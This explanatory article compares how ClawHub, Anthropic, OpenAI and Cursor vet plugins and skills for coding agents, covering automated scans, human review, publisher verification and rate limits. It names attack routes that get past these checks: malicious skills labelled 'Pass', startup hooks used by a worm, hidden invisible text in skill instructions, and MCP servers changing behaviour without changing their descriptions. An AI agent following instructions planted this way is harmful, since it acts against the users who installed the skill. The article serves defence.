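ClawHub's scanning rules have become stricter since they were introduced in February. At first, OpenClaw scanned skills after publication and left those flagged as suspicious available with a warning. Now, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, a new release stays out of search and can't be installed until it passes automated checks. ClawHub doesn't publish a release if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time.

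The checks combine NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G and ClawScan. An earlier copy of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* also listed VirusTotal, but the current page doesn't. ClawHub also rejects skills that contain compiled Python files, because Tencent's scanner can't yet inspect them.

Each listing shows an audit status and a risk level. The audit status indicates how users should react, with labels such as "Pass", "Review", "Warn" and "Malicious". The risk level, from low to high, describes how much the skill could do if it worked as intended. A legitimate skill that publishes articles might get "Review" and a medium risk level because it can act through the user's account. OpenClaw says that a pass doesn't guarantee that a skill is safe. Of the two fake TradingView assistants that Unit 42 found on ClawHub this year, one was labeled "Pass" and the other "Review".

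The marketplaces for coding-agent plugins add different amounts of human review:

| Marketplace | Who can publish | Before a first listing | When the plugin changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Open to the public | Automated checks | Automated checks |
| Anthropic's directory | People who can change the plugin's GitHub repository | Automated checks, then approval by a reviewer in most cases | Automated checks, with a reviewer publishing each version by default |
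| OpenAI's directory | People and businesses with a verified identity | Automated scans and human review | A new package for changed skills, but only automated checks for most changes to a hosted MCP server |
| Cursor Marketplace | A small group of trusted partners | Manual review | Manual review |

Anthropic scans every version of a plugin and holds some for a reviewer to read. By default, a reviewer publishes the rest, but Anthropic doesn't say how closely the reviewer looks at a version that has passed the scan. Anthropic can also let a plugin's later versions go live without a reviewer if they pass the scan. If one fails the security scan, all further versions wait until a reviewer has cleared the plugin.

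OpenAI has two rules that directly address attacks on coding agents. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, its directory doesn't accept plugins with lifecycle hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session. The Miasma worm used startup commands of this kind. OpenAI also rejects unsupported invisible characters in the names and descriptions of plugins and skills. The published rule doesn't cover a skill's main instructions, so the security scan that every skill must pass has to catch any hidden text there.

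Hosted MCP servers are harder to vet because they run on the publisher's computers. OpenAI scans them daily and holds back changes to a tool's description that it considers a problem. But a publisher could change what the tool does with a user's data without changing its description, and a daily scan of descriptions might not reveal that.

All these marketplaces need a way to correct false alarms. Anthropic and OpenAI let publishers appeal. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that ClawHub can lift a hold after confirming a false alarm and that owners can see why their listing was hidden. ClawHub also warns or bans publishers who repeatedly break its rules.

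### Open registries, curated lists and verified publishers

Manual review of everything is the strictest of these arrangements, and Cursor can do it because it lists few plugins. Cursor's *Marketplace security* says that staff review every plugin and every update, and that all plugins must be open source so that outsiders can inspect them too. This review can cause long delays. In *Pending Review* (2026), a post on Cursor's forum, the developers of a plugin called Xpoz said they had submitted it about three weeks earlier and heard nothing. Security fixes for listed plugins also have to wait for review.

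The same method would be expensive for ClawHub. It gained almost 32,000 skills in the 91 days before the June count, or about 350 a day. If a careful review took half an hour, the registry would need about 22 people reading full time to keep up with new skills, and more to read the updates. Many authors of small free tools would also not submit them if they had to wait weeks. An open registry offers a much wider choice because it skips this review, but users then have to decide for themselves what to trust.

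**Verifying publishers** takes less effort than reading their code and works well against impersonation. ClawHub requires the first part of a scoped plugin name to match the account that publishes it, so a stranger can't release a plugin under OpenClaw's name. ClawHub also prevents publishers from tagging their own skills as "official" or "verified". Confirming publishers' identities also makes bans more effective, because a banned publisher can't simply open another account.

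Limiting how many submissions each publisher can make helps for a similar reason. One ClawHub account published 354 malicious skills in three days. Anthropic allows an organisation ten submissions in any 24 hours. Under that limit, submitting 354 skills would have taken one organisation more than a month, or a dozen organisations three days. A scanner would also have had time to catch some of the early ones before the rest were submitted.

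But knowing who published a plugin doesn't show that the plugin is safe. An honest publisher can make the kind of mistake that Li and colleagues found in 315 skills, and an attacker who steals a verified publisher's account inherits its reputation. Users can also mistake a badge for proof of safety. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* says that an "OpenAI Verified" badge reflects a review for quality, reliability and usefulness. Security is not on that list, although the directory's ordinary checks cover it.

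A company is probably best off keeping its own short list of approved skills, drawn from both open and curated sources. It may need only 30, in which case a scanner that wrongly flags 5% of harmless skills would raise one or two false alarms. Someone can investigate those in an afternoon and also read the rest of the skills, which no public registry could do at its scale. The company should then pin the versions it has read and review each new version before accepting it.
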